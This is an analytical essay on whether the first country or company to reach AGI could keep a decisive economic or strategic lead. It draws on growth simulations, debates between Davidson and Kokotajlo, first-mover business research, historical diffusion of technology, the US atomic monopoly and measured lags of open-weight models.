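If λx and λh are both −0.2 and developers learn a great deal from use (β = 0.9), the tipping point is a μ of about 0.036. On RAND's scale, that is roughly an extra 3.6 percent of GDP invested in AI infrastructure every year. If β is only 0.2, the tipping point rises to 10 percent of GDP, which Sytsma compares to wartime mobilisation. In late 2025, worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure was running at about 0.4 percent of world GDP. A leader could therefore become dominant through investment alone, but it would probably have to invest on a much larger scale than current spending.

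### Four thousand simulated races

Nobody has measured most of these terms for AGI. Sytsma therefore ran 4,000 simulations, drawing the terms' values at random from wide ranges. The simulations covered head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, with fast and slow investment.

In about 20 percent of the runs the follower caught up, and this share barely changed with the length of the head start. This is expected, because the head start sets only the initial size of the gap, and the feedback terms determine whether it grows. But a longer head start did bring extreme gaps sooner. The leader became 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years in 39 percent of the runs with a 3-month head start and slow investment, and in 62 percent of those with a 24-month head start and fast investment. To get that far ahead from equality over 20 years, the leader's economy must grow about 26 percentage points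 faster than the follower's every year.

In the remaining runs, the gap was growing but did not reach 100-fold in time. The leader in these runs was on average only 30 percent richer after 20 years. These runs still count as a decisive economic advantage because the gap is growing, but a government deciding how hard to race would also care how large the gap is. Rich countries often differ by 30 percent today without one dominating the other.

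Self-reinforcing AI progress accounts for nearly all of the extreme outcomes. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942, or 96 percent, had a positive λx. These runs took about ten years on average to reach that gap, less than the other 82. The loop between income and hardware produced 80 of those 82 runs. The development flywheel produced only 2, because growing deployment soon runs into a shortage of hardware.

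### Why the percentages are not probabilities

About half of the simulated leaders became 100 times as rich as their followers, but this doesn't mean that the first country to reach AGI has a 50 percent chance of doing the same. Sytsma drew λx evenly from the range −0.30 to 0.50. Because 62.5 percent of that range is above zero, his choice of range gave most of the simulated worlds self-reinforcing AI progress.

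His own figures show how much this matters. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those (roughly 78 percent) reached the 100-fold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so did (about 5 percent). Someone who accepted the rest of the model but put the chance of self-reinforcing progress at one in ten would expect a 100-fold gap about 13 percent of the time, instead of 51 percent. RAND warns against treating the results as a forecast.

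The upper limit of 0.50 has a weak foundation. Sytsma starts from estimates by Eth and Davidson (2025) that software progress doubles the effect of a given amount of computation every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year, and that automating AI research could make this three to six times as fast. He takes a fourfold speed-up. He then assumes that half of software progress matters for technology in the broad sense, and that a quarter of the speed-up survives as a gap after rivals have copied what they can:

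0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

The quarter is a guess about how well rivals copy, which is what people disagree about. The calculation also seems to measure the wrong thing, because it gives the speed at which the gap widens, whereas λx is that speed divided by the size of the gap. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. With a λx of 0.53, the leader pulls away faster and faster, rather than by a steady 0.53 a year.

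The ranges for learning and adoption also favour divergence. Sytsma found no evidence for estimating β and ρ, so he let each range from 0 to 1, which makes their product 0.25 on average. For typical negative values of λx and λz, the flywheel needs a product of only about 0.03. In most of the runs without an intelligence explosion, then, scarce hardware was the main thing that kept the leader's flywheel from running away.

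The model also assumes that the rate of catching up is constant, however far behind the follower is, which pushes the result in the same direction. In reality, a follower that is far behind has more to copy and more to gain from copying it, as poorer countries have sometimes shown by growing faster than rich ones. RAND acknowledges that if catching up sped up as the gap grew, fewer leads would run away, and those that did would end in a very large but finite gap.

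Better evidence about λx would improve the estimate more than anything else. λx is positive only if the leader gets more help from AI in its research than its rivals do. Signs that AI is speeding up AI research would not be enough, because help that reaches every developer makes all of them faster without widening the gap.

### If people remain necessary, or AI can't be controlled

Like Korinek's formula for an economy with AGI, the model treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour. RAND tests this assumption in an appendix and finds that dropping it doesn't necessarily prevent a decisive economic advantage.

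The answer depends on how easily AI can replace human labour, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose AI already provides nine times as much labour as people do. If it is a perfect substitute, 10 percent more AI adds about 9 percent to effective labour. With an elasticity of 2, the same increase adds about 7.5 percent, so the feedback is only a little weaker. With an elasticity of one half, it adds only about 1 percent, because some human work is essential and the shortage of people holds back the leader however many machines it builds. RAND's conclusion that the feedback recovers its full strength as AI spreads applies only to elasticities above 1. AGI that could do *nearly* all valuable work might have an elasticity above or below 1, depending on how essential the remaining work was.

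Sytsma also assumes that whoever owns AGI can control it. Unlike the game-theory models, this one does not include a greater risk of disaster for countries that hurry. A leader that spent six months of its lead on safety tests would have a smaller lead to build on, and one that lost control of its AI might not benefit from its lead at all. The simulated income gaps therefore represent what a leader could gain if nothing went badly wrong.

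### Acting after the gap has opened

Sytsma tested whether the follower can wait to act until a lead starts to look dangerous. He took the runs that ended in a 100-fold gap, went back to the moment when the leader first became five times as rich as the follower, and let the follower respond. Under *denial*, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains, which slows research and data centre construction. Under *containment*, it uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's systems out of other countries' markets.

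| Percentage of 100-fold gaps prevented | Weak policy | Medium policy | Strong policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, with self-reinforcing AI progress | 3.0 | 6.2 | 11.5 |
| Denial, without it | 30.1 | 67.5 | 92.8 |
| Containment, with self-reinforcing AI progress | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Containment, without it | 9.6 | 14.5 | 19.3 |

Denial works well against a lead that comes from deployment and investment, because it interrupts that loop in several places. It does little against a lead that comes from self-reinforcing research. When it fails to prevent the 100-fold gap, even strong denial delays it by only 1.3 years on average. Denial works better if the follower starts while the gap is still small, in which case strong denial prevents about a quarter of the extreme outcomes that involve self-reinforcing progress.

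The contrast partly reflects the size of the policies that Sytsma chose. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, so it turns λx negative only when λx starts below 0.06, which is about an eighth of the range from 0 to 0.50. A larger reduction would have made denial look more effective. The figures for leads without self-reinforcing progress also come from only about 80 runs. And a follower can use denial only if it controls something the leader needs.

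These results also bear on job losses. A leader that slowed the adoption of AI to protect workers would have roughly the same effect on itself as containment, which makes deployment respond less to better technology. In the model, more than 99 percent of leaders with self-reinforcing research still reach the 100-fold gap under containment, with a delay of about a month at most. A leader without self-reinforcing research has more to lose, since its lead depends on putting AI to work. A government that is already well ahead and expects an intelligence explosion therefore has less reason than others to sacrifice its workers for the sake of deployment. The comparison doesn't cover a tax that takes money away from research.

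### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

The economies in this model don't trade goods with each other, although trade is one of the main ways a follower can benefit from someone else's inventions. Trade is central to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), in which Tom Davidson asks whether a country could peacefully come to produce more than 99 percent of the world's output. Davidson, whose estimates with Eth underlie the upper limit for λx, describes his conclusions as speculative and lightly held.

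If two countries both grow at 3 percent a year, the larger one never gets relatively larger. Davidson thinks AGI could change this, because a country could turn its output into more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output, and so on. The growth rate would itself keep rising. He notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much. To illustrate the idea, he uses the formula

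Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − k·Y₀·t)

in which Y₀ is a country's initial output, t is time, and the growth rate at any moment is k times current output. A country with twice the output therefore grows twice as fast. Suppose that the smaller country starts at 3 percent and the larger one at 6 percent. The larger economy is 3.5 times as big after 10 years and 26 times as big after 16. Soon after that the formula gives infinite output, so it can describe only a phase of growth, before the economy runs into physical limits.

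In this example, the smaller country is always about 17 years behind the larger one, but the ratio between their outputs rises because economies grow more in 17 years as growth speeds up. A footnote in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* makes the same point with a leader whose economy is 50 percent larger. At today's growth rate of 3 percent, the leader is 14 years ahead. If output eventually doubles every two years, 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large.

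AI companies usually measure their leads in months, however. If output doubles every two years, a six-month lead makes the leader only 19 percent larger. A six-month lead would produce a 128-fold gap only if output doubled about every 26 days. Davidson thinks doubling times of a few weeks are plausible at the limits of technology. But the shorter a country's lead, the faster growth must become to produce the same gap, and the lead has to last until growth is that fast.

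### Trade and the need for a majority

The argument is much weaker if other countries trade among themselves, because the leader then has to outgrow all of them together. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output, so a bloc of all other countries would start three times as large and outgrow it. By Davidson's reasoning, a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

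He thinks a lead in AI might be enough to get there. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. If the American economy grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world, it would produce about 72 percent of world output, and China would reach two thirds with the same relative growth. The British example shows at most that large shifts can happen. Britain's rise took 400 years, and an eightfold increase is easier for a country that starts at 1 percent than for one that starts at 25. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so a bloc has a much easier task than a single country.

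No country can make everything it needs, either. For example, the most advanced chips require machines from ASML, a Dutch company. If the United States suddenly stopped trading, it might have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson replies that a leader could separate its economy gradually, or threaten to do so to get better terms. A temporary loss of output might seem worth it to a government that expected its economy to double every year afterwards.

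Countries in a bloc might also worry that some members would later outgrow the rest. If 51 members of a group of 100 equals outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the other 25. Davidson doubts this fear would stop them. A shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and the government of a single country could prevent part of its economy from breaking away.

### The leader has to try

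Davidson finds the spread of technology the hardest objection to answer. Others can study a leader's products instead of making the same discoveries themselves. OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1, which included a graph of how performance improved with more computation, was enough to make similar systems much easier to build. Customers can also distill a model they rent, or take a robot apart to see how it works.

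The leader's own companies would spread the technology by pursuing profit. An American AI system is worth more if it can direct factories and workers, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. AI developed in California might therefore instruct workers in German factories to build robots, which would build more robots in Germany. If several American companies were competing for the contract, the German manufacturer might keep most of the gains. A monopolist might keep most of them, though the German government could still tax production in Germany. How much a follower receives therefore depends partly on how many companies in the leading country can offer the same service.

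A government that wanted its country to outgrow the rest of the world would have to forbid many of these sales. Each sale makes the leading country richer, but foreigners also learn from it, which reduces the leader's share of future output. Davidson therefore concludes that a leader could outgrow the world only if it "tries hard to prevent technological diffusion". It would have to give up some income and override its own companies, which might lose the business to Chinese competitors. He thinks an alliance led by the United States might restrict diffusion to authoritarian countries by extending its existing controls on chip exports. A small group that seized power in a coup and used obedient AI to run the country could also impose such restrictions.

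This condition counts against treating AGI as a prize that automatically goes to whoever builds it first. If Davidson is right, a large prize gap would result partly from the leader's policy, and the leader could choose a different one. But a follower can't be sure that it will, and current export controls give the follower reason to expect that it won't.

A leader could use resources in space to make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. When growth on Earth reaches its limits, the followers should catch up, unless the leader has already claimed most of the energy and materials elsewhere in the solar system. It is unclear whether a country with 60 percent of the world's output could take more than 60 percent of those resources, but even a proportional share, taken when its lead was greatest, would preserve that lead.

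Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world, which he thinks is unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, and would then have to acquire more physical capital than everyone else owned before the monopoly ended. Suppose it bought $1 trillion of self-replicating robots and factories with nine months of the monopoly left. To overtake the rest of the world, which owns about $400 trillion, its stock would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson estimates one doubling a year for the period just after AGI. He later decided that the time should be counted from when AI had finished improving its own software, by which point doubling might be faster. The company would also need its government not to intervene, although the government would have strong reasons to intervene.

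### Do secrets spread faster when everything else does?

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) argued earlier that a leader could stay ahead without such a large effort. He assumed that AI would bring another Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. He argued that several times since the first one began, the strongest power could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. At the faster pace, a lead of four months to three years might be worth as much as a 30-year lead had been. But leaks and spying would speed up only a little, because they depend on people. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four more years to build a bomb.

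Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. A company with 100 secret ideas is a year ahead of rivals that discover 100 ideas a year. If everyone starts working ten times as fast, the rivals need only about five weeks to discover the same 100 ideas, and the company would need 1,000 secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

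Kokotajlo compared two such projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If both projects rely entirely on their own discoveries, the distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second stays three seconds behind. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the lead in time becomes much shorter. Kokotajlo concluded that it is hard for a project to keep its lead if it makes only a small part of the world's progress. He still thought that a company with 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have a large enough share to keep its lead.

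The correction did not affect his claim that leaks and spying happen at human speed, and he returned to it in the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*. If the leading economy is developing 100 times as fast as normal, engineers elsewhere may still need months to take apart a new product and work out how to make it, and by then the product would be obsolete. AI would also replace the researchers who now carry secrets from one company to another, so fewer people could leak them. On this view, even a small country with a head start of years, or possibly months, could outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

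Davidson answered that AI should speed up copying at least as much as inventing, because a copier starts with clues. Kokotajlo had been imagining human engineers trying to catch up with a superintelligence, while Davidson was imagining a Europe that used American AI, and Chinese AI six months behind it. Kokotajlo replied that six months could be an enormous gap during an intelligence explosion. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote, the AI of a project six months behind has not yet matched the best human researchers when the leader's algorithms are improving at 100 times the normal rate.

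Davidson accepted that copying might be too slow, but only while software was improving so quickly. Once that rapid improvement stopped, the followers would obtain AI about as good as the leader's. The followers would then have time to recover if building the new robots and factories took many more years. Kokotajlo expects the software and industrial explosions to overlap, so the leader would already have most of the useful factories by the time the followers had good AI.

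Much of the disagreement therefore concerns how fast physical production grows. If factories and robots double every year, a follower six months behind in software misses less than one doubling. If they double every month, the follower misses six, and the leader's stock grows 64-fold in that time. Evidence about software alone can't show which is more likely.

### From economic size to power

A country that outgrew its rivals would not necessarily control them. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that AGI doesn't automatically lead to dominance, and describes five mechanisms by which the United States or China could gain or lose power from it. Even the leader could lose power. On Davidson's route, for instance, the leader has to withhold technology from much of the world, and the countries it shuts out might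 turn to its rival.

RAND also leaves open whether a decisive economic advantage would bring political or military control, because that depends on institutions, deterrence and governments' choices. Nuclear weapons already keep the United States from dictating to Russia or North Korea, though both have much smaller economies. A leader would need technology that made those weapons useless, and extreme wealth would help pay for it. Kokotajlo has this kind of technological advantage in mind when he compares old fleets with new ones. Davidson deliberately excludes from his argument the possibility that rivals would intervene by force.

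The growth models also measure a follower's position only relative to the leader's. If the leader's income rises 200-fold while the follower's doubles, two countries that began as equals end up with a 100-fold gap, though the follower's citizens are twice as rich as before. A government that cares mainly about living standards may find this acceptable, while one that fears foreign control may consider it a disaster. A government that finds it acceptable has little reason to leave its workers unprotected in order to come first, unless delay would also deprive it of the technology.

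## What happened to first movers in earlier technologies

Whether an AGI leader could stay ahead depends largely on how fast others can copy it, and nobody knows that yet. The evidence from older technologies is better, because business researchers have studied what happened to the firms that opened new markets, and historians have studied the same question for countries.

### How pioneers came to look so successful

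In the early 1980s, business schools taught that the way to win a market was to enter it first, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. Much of the evidence came from PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategy), a database in which companies described their own business units. William Robinson and Claes Fornell used it in 1985 to compare 371 consumer goods businesses. Pioneers had an average market share of 29 percent, compared with 17 percent for early followers and 12 percent for late entrants. Robinson later found a similar pattern among 1,209 industrial goods businesses.

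In their 1988 survey, *First-Mover Advantages*, Lieberman and Montgomery questioned whether market share figures are evidence of a first-mover advantage. Every pioneer has the whole market until a competitor enters, so a large share at some point doesn't show that going first was profitable. They wanted researchers to look at profits and to agree on a definition of "first mover."

The PIMS data had two other weaknesses. Companies decided for themselves whether they were pioneers, and 52 percent said they were, including direct competitors in the same market. The survey also covered only companies that still existed.

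### The pioneers that disappeared

In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) used accounts written while each market was young to identify the first firm to sell in each of 36 product categories, from sewing machines to video games, whether or not it had survived. They drew on 450 articles and 125 books.

Of the 36 pioneers, 17 had failed, meaning that their brands were no longer on sale in the category they had pioneered. The average market share of all 36 was 10 percent, while the 19 survivors averaged 19 percent. Leaving out the failures therefore almost doubles the apparent advantage of going first, which is an example of survivorship bias.

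Survivorship bias explains about half of the difference between Golder and Tellis's 10 percent and the figure of about 30 percent in earlier studies. Golder and Tellis attribute most of the rest to mistaken identity, because when a company dominates a market for decades, both the company and everyone else come to believe it was first. An earlier study had treated Miller Lite as the first light beer, but Trommer's Red Letter went on sale 14 years before it. Chux sold disposable nappies 11 years before Pampers. A 2005 article about first movers on the business site Zawya names Gillette's safety razors and Sony's personal stereos as successful examples, but in Golder and Tellis's records, Star sold safety razors 27 years before Gillette, and Panasonic sold personal stereos nine years before Sony.

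Only four of the 36 pioneers still led their markets. In the categories that began after the Second World War, the pioneer typically led for five years. The firms that led while a market was growing fastest did much better. Their average share was 28 percent, 8 percent of them had failed, and 53 percent still led. They had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years in the postwar categories. Golder and Tellis think these firms succeeded because they spotted the opportunity and committed large resources to it.

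That comparison favors early leaders, because the study counts firms as early leaders only if they were already winning, while it defines pioneers by when they entered. The early leaders' average leaves out the many other firms that must have entered five or ten years late, spent heavily and failed. So the study is good evidence that pioneers often lose, but weaker evidence that a company would do better by planning to come second.

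### Was Xerox a pioneer?

The results also depend on how researchers define a market. Golder and Tellis count Xerox as a follower in copying machines because 3M had sold its Thermofax copier since 1950, nine years before Xerox entered. Lieberman and Montgomery (1998), in *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages*, reply that Thermofax needed coated paper, and that Xerox could reasonably count as the pioneer of plain-paper copying. Golder and Tellis had already argued that if researchers may define markets this narrowly, every leader becomes the pioneer of its own small category, and no evidence could count against the theory of first-mover advantage. The same dispute could arise over AGI, since any leading developer can find some definition of it that it was first to meet.

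Researchers' methods have strongly influenced their findings. Pieter VanderWerf and John Mahon examined 90 tests of first-mover advantage from 22 studies. They looked at whether each study measured success by market share, chose industries that might favour pioneers, ignored differences in the firms' abilities, or left out failures. A study with all four features had a 99 percent chance of finding that pioneers did better, compared with 8 percent for a study with none. But leaving out failures had no significant effect of its own. Golder and Tellis's calculation is more direct evidence on that point, because it compares the same pioneers with and without the failures, but it covers only 36 categories.

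Even allowing for the criticism, first movers have some advantage. Among money market funds, which competitors can copy easily, Lieberman and Montgomery report average market shares of 29.2 percent for first movers, 19.2 percent for second movers and 5.7 percent for third movers. This doesn't seem to be simply because pioneers are better companies. A study of 171 firms found that pioneers had different skills from later entrants, but their skills were not better overall.

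Profits follow a different pattern from market share. William Boulding and Markus Christen found in 2003 that pioneers were more profitable than followers for about 12 to 14 years, then less profitable because their long-run costs were higher. A temporary advantage of that length might satisfy an investor, but it would not satisfy a government hoping for permanent leadership.

Copying has also become faster. In a study of 46 major innovations cited by Lieberman and Montgomery, the average time before a first competitor appeared fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. The economist Edwin Mansfield found that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65 percent of the pioneer's cost, and that they duplicated 60 percent of such innovations within four years. Asked in 2026 what decades of research had established, Lieberman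 told UCLA Anderson Review that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", though he added that being first is better in some circumstances.

### Fast technologies and fast markets

*The Half-Truth of First-Mover Advantage* (Harvard Business Review, 2005), by Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla, argues that whether a first mover gains an advantage depends on how quickly the technology improves and how quickly the market grows.

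| Technology | Market | Brief advantage for the first mover | Lasting advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | Unlikely | Very likely |
| Slow | Fast | Very likely | Likely |
| Fast | Slow | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| Fast | Fast | Likely | Very unlikely |

When technology improves slowly, the pioneer has time to build a brand and serve each new group of customers before anyone offers something better. Rivals can overtake the pioneer if the technology improves quickly. The pioneer is in a worse position still if the market also grows slowly, because it pays for years of development before many people want to buy, as with early digital cameras.

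Chatbots belong in the last row because both the models and the number of users have grown very quickly. The first company to offer AGI as a consumer product should therefore expect to do well for a while and then lose its advantage. Hospitals, courts and government departments belong in the third row because they buy more slowly. The first company to sell to them may not get even a brief advantage, because its system could be out of date before they finish testing it.

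A new generation of technology can erase a first mover's lead. In a 2016 study, Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas found that the European companies that pioneered second-generation mobile telephone networks had larger market shares and profits than their rivals, but lost both advantages when the third generation arrived.

Samsung is an important exception. It entered the memory chip business late, in the 1980s, with a design licensed from the American company Micron. It then pioneered one generation of chips after another. Lieberman and Montgomery explain that prices were high at the start of each generation, when Samsung had little competition, and that it used the profits to develop the next one. This cycle is a small version of the feedback in RAND's growth model. The cycle also needed a lot of outside money to start, and it made Samsung the leader in one industry, not in the whole economy.

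Suarez and Lanzolla (2007), in *The role of environmental dynamics in building a first mover advantage theory*, treat the pace of technology as part of a firm's environment, outside its control. In their account, fast progress hurts the leader because it mostly helps everyone else. Their most important assumption for AGI is that progress comes from outside the firm, because an intelligence explosion that rivals couldn't share would help the leader.

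### Inventing a technology or spreading it

Pioneers sometimes fail because the things their products depend on aren't ready. Makers of chip-printing equipment who moved first to a new generation did badly when the masks and light-sensitive chemicals their machines needed still had unsolved problems. Countries can have the same problem on a larger scale. Electricity was of little use to factories until they were redesigned around it.

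Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) presents a theory of national power based on general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computers, which keep improving and find uses throughout the economy. Ding argues that these technologies have their largest effects decades after they are invented, and that the country that gets them into the most workplaces benefits most. To spread them that widely, he argues, a country needs many ordinary engineers and technicians more than it needs a few brilliant inventors.

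Ding argued against the older leading-sector theory, which George Modelski and William Thompson developed in *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996). On this view, a few new industries grow much faster than the rest of the economy, and the country that dominates innovation in them collects monopoly profits, exports the products and turns the wealth into military strength, as Britain did with cotton and iron. Applied to AI, the leading-sector theory implies that the decisive contest is between developers, while Ding's theory implies that it is between the firms that adopt AI.

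The second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, is his clearest case. Germany had the most impressive science-based industry of the period, and by 1913 it was making well over 80 percent of the world's synthetic dyes. But the United States, not Germany, overtook Britain. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that the British and American economies were about the same size in 1870, and that by 1913 the American one was 2.3 times as large. Income per person was also higher in America than in Britain by then, while Germany was still well behind both.

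Ding explains the change in rank with machine tools, which cut metal precisely enough to make interchangeable parts. American manufacturers used them to make guns, then sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. Standard screw threads let parts from different workshops fit together, and the land-grant colleges, which Congress began funding in 1862, trained many mechanical engineers. Electricity came too late to explain the change. Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories.

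The United States also led in some new industries, which fits the leading-sector theory. In 1913 it made about four times as much steel as Britain. It had more land and minerals, a huge domestic market and millions of immigrants, which would have helped it overtake Britain whatever its engineers did. These advantages make it hard to tell how much of America's rise came from the spread of machine tools.

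A leading sector can also matter in war, even if it doesn't decide which economy is largest. German chemists had learned to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and BASF opened a factory to do it in 1913. When the British navy cut off Germany's imports of Chilean nitrates a year later, the process helped keep the German army supplied with explosives. A government could accept Ding's whole argument about economic growth and still fear that a rival would develop a technology with military uses first.

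If Ding is right about AI, retraining displaced workers may help a country compete, but governments also have a reason to oppose measures that slow adoption, such as rules against replacing staff. His theory would need revising if AGI could install itself, redesign factories and train its users, because the long delay between invention and use might shrink.

### The advantages of coming late

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that a country could benefit from being behind. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, an essay from the early 1950s, he observed that a late industrialiser could borrow technology that others had spent decades developing. The further behind it was, the more there was to borrow, and the faster it could grow once it started. He estimated that Russian industry grew by about 8 percent a year in the 1890s.

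Countries that industrialised after Britain bought the newest machines, built large factories and found substitutes for whatever they lacked. British manufacturers had financed themselves gradually from their own profits. Germany had less private capital to invest, so its large banks financed heavy industry. Russia was also short of private capital and its banks were weak, so the state raised the money through taxes. Gerschenkron argued that being behind created an opportunity, but that a country could take it only if it had an institution capable of organising a very large investment.

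Many countries had no such institution. Lant Pritchett estimated in *Divergence, Big Time* (1997) that the ratio between incomes in the richest and poorest countries grew about fivefold between 1870 and 1990, even though the poorest had the most technology to borrow. Followers therefore don't generally catch up, though capable ones often do. Gerschenkron's cases suggest that a country like China, which has engineers, factories and a government able to direct investment, catches up faster the further behind it is, rather than at the constant rate in RAND's growth model. For a country without reliable electricity, the rate may be close to zero.

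This difference matters for the prize gap. If AGI behaves like earlier industrial technologies, two great powers deciding how hard to race should expect the loser to eventually recover much of the lost ground. Countries outside the race have less reason to expect to catch up, and whether the winner chooses to share may matter more to them.

### Four years with the only atomic bomb

The best historical example of a military lead is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. The Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, so the monopoly lasted just over four years.

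The Soviet scientists had several of the usual advantages of a follower. They knew that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known when they started. The American government had published a general account of the project within days of Hiroshima, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had passed detailed designs to Soviet intelligence. The first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of the one that destroyed Nagasaki. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium itself.

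American officials disagreed about how long their monopoly on the atomic bomb would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime science, predicted in 1944 that a capable rival could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought it might take 20. In July 1949, the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one the next month, so the American government had been planning around a lead that was almost over.

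The US nuclear monopoly did bring some benefits. Japan surrendered within a week of the second bomb, though historians disagree about how much the Soviet declaration of war that same week contributed. The bomb also let the United States send most of its soldiers home while still promising to defend Western Europe.

The American atomic monopoly did not give Washington control over Soviet behaviour. While it lasted, Stalin imposed communist governments on most of Eastern Europe, and in June 1948 he blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but they lacked the equipment to carry atomic bombs. An airlift supplied the city until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. Fear of the bomb may have discouraged him from shooting down the transport planes, but it didn't prevent the blockade.

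One reason is that the United States had few bombs: nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and about 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied the plan for an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but would not by itself bring about surrender. Meanwhile, the Soviet army might have overrun Western Europe.

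The other reason is that the American government didn't want to use its lead that way. Some prominent people proposed attacking the Soviet Union, or threatening to, before it had a bomb. Truman's administration rejected preventive war, and in 1946 it offered to put atomic energy under international control through the Baruch Plan, which Moscow refused. No one can know what Truman would have done with a larger arsenal. By 1955 the United States had more than 2,000 nuclear weapons, so if the monopoly had lasted until then, a shortage of bombs would no longer have held the country back.

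The United States had more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union for many years after 1949, but that lead became much less valuable once the Soviet Union could destroy a few American or European cities in return. The American lead in hydrogen bombs was shorter, about three years from the first full-scale American test in 1952 to the first Soviet test of a comparable design. In terms of the four claims people make about winning the AI race, the United States had a lead and gained something from it, but it never had a decisive strategic advantage, even when it had a monopoly on the most destructive weapon in existence.

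### When the technology does the research

In all these cases people did the research, and the leader's inventions were of only limited help in developing the next ones. Having atomic bombs, for example, did not make American physicists think faster. An AGI that could do research would help its developer more, and the historical record is a poor guide to how much more.

Some earlier technologies also contributed partly to their own improvement. Machine tools make the parts for better machine tools, and engineers use computers to design new chips. But the makers sold these products, so followers benefited too. In the 1850s, for example, the British government equipped its rifle factory at Enfield with American machines. If AI developers also rent out their best systems, earlier technologies may be a reasonable guide to how long a lead will last.

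If a developer keeps its best system for its own researchers, the atomic bomb is a closer comparison. Followers can't buy the system or take it apart, so they know only that it is possible and whatever spies and former employees can tell them. The Soviet Union needed four years to catch up under those conditions, but a copy of the 1945 bomb was enough to end the American monopoly. In an intelligence explosion, the leader's system would keep improving while followers tried to match it.

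The plutonium shortage that weakened the nuclear monopoly might not have a parallel in AI either. Plutonium took years to accumulate, whereas a developer can run many copies of a new model on chips it already owns as soon as training finishes. A lead of a few months might therefore give a large advantage in research or cyberattacks, but a much smaller one in anything that requires new physical equipment.

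American restraint between 1945 and 1949 is also weak evidence of how the first country to reach AGI would behave, because it is a single case of a democracy that had just fought a world war and had few atomic bombs. Rival governments can therefore reasonably fear coming second, even though most pioneers lose their lead.

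## Whether leads last in today's AI industry

AI companies have been competing to sell large language models for about four years, long enough to measure how quickly a lead disappears. Researchers have the best measurements for the lead of closed models over open-weight models. Companies rent out closed models while keeping the trained parameters (the weights) secret. Since Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, the same figures give a rough idea of America's lead over China, but only a rough one because Amazon publishes some of its weights and Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed.

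### Three months or eight

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December 2026. Raschka measured each model's lag by finding the first day on which a closed model on public sale had scored as high on an index of test results. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

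These figures depend on the date of the count. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out, and the lag then grew daily because nobody released a better open-weight model. But Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot had unveiled the model on 23 October. Measured to that date, the lag was 52 days.

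The research organisation Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging over time. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The lag averaged four months. To test for significance, Epoch AI recalculated its index many times on random resamples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as level if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5 percent of them. A model that is probably worse can therefore count as having caught up. When Epoch AI required the best estimate of the open-weight model's score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.

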